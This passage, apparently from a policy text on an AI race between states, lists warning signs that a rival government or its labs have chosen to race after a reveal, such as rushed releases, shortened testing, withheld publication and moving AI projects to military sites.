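- After the reveal, the rival's laboratories bring forward releases, shorten their testing or stop publishing. One early release may be ordinary competition, but all three together suggest that the government or the companies have decided to race.
- The rival moves AI projects into protected military sites or gives junior commanders more authority to respond to an attack. It may be preparing to strike, or it may expect the sender to strike first, and the sender should contact it before showing anything else.
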